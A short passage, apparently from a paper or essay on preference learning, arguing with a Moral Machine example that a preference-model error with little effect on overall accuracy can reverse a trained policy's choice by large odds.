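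Such a test might find that an error with little effect on a preference model's overall accuracy can reverse the trained policy's choice, as the Moral Machine data suggest. Agrawal and colleagues' hybrid model predicted that about 70% of people would let a car kill a jaywalker to save an animal, when the true figure was about 30%. This error barely affected the model's overall accuracy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral starting model, a policy trained on the prediction would favour killing the jaywalker by nearly 5,000 to 1, while a policy trained on the true figure would favour saving the jaywalker by the same odds.
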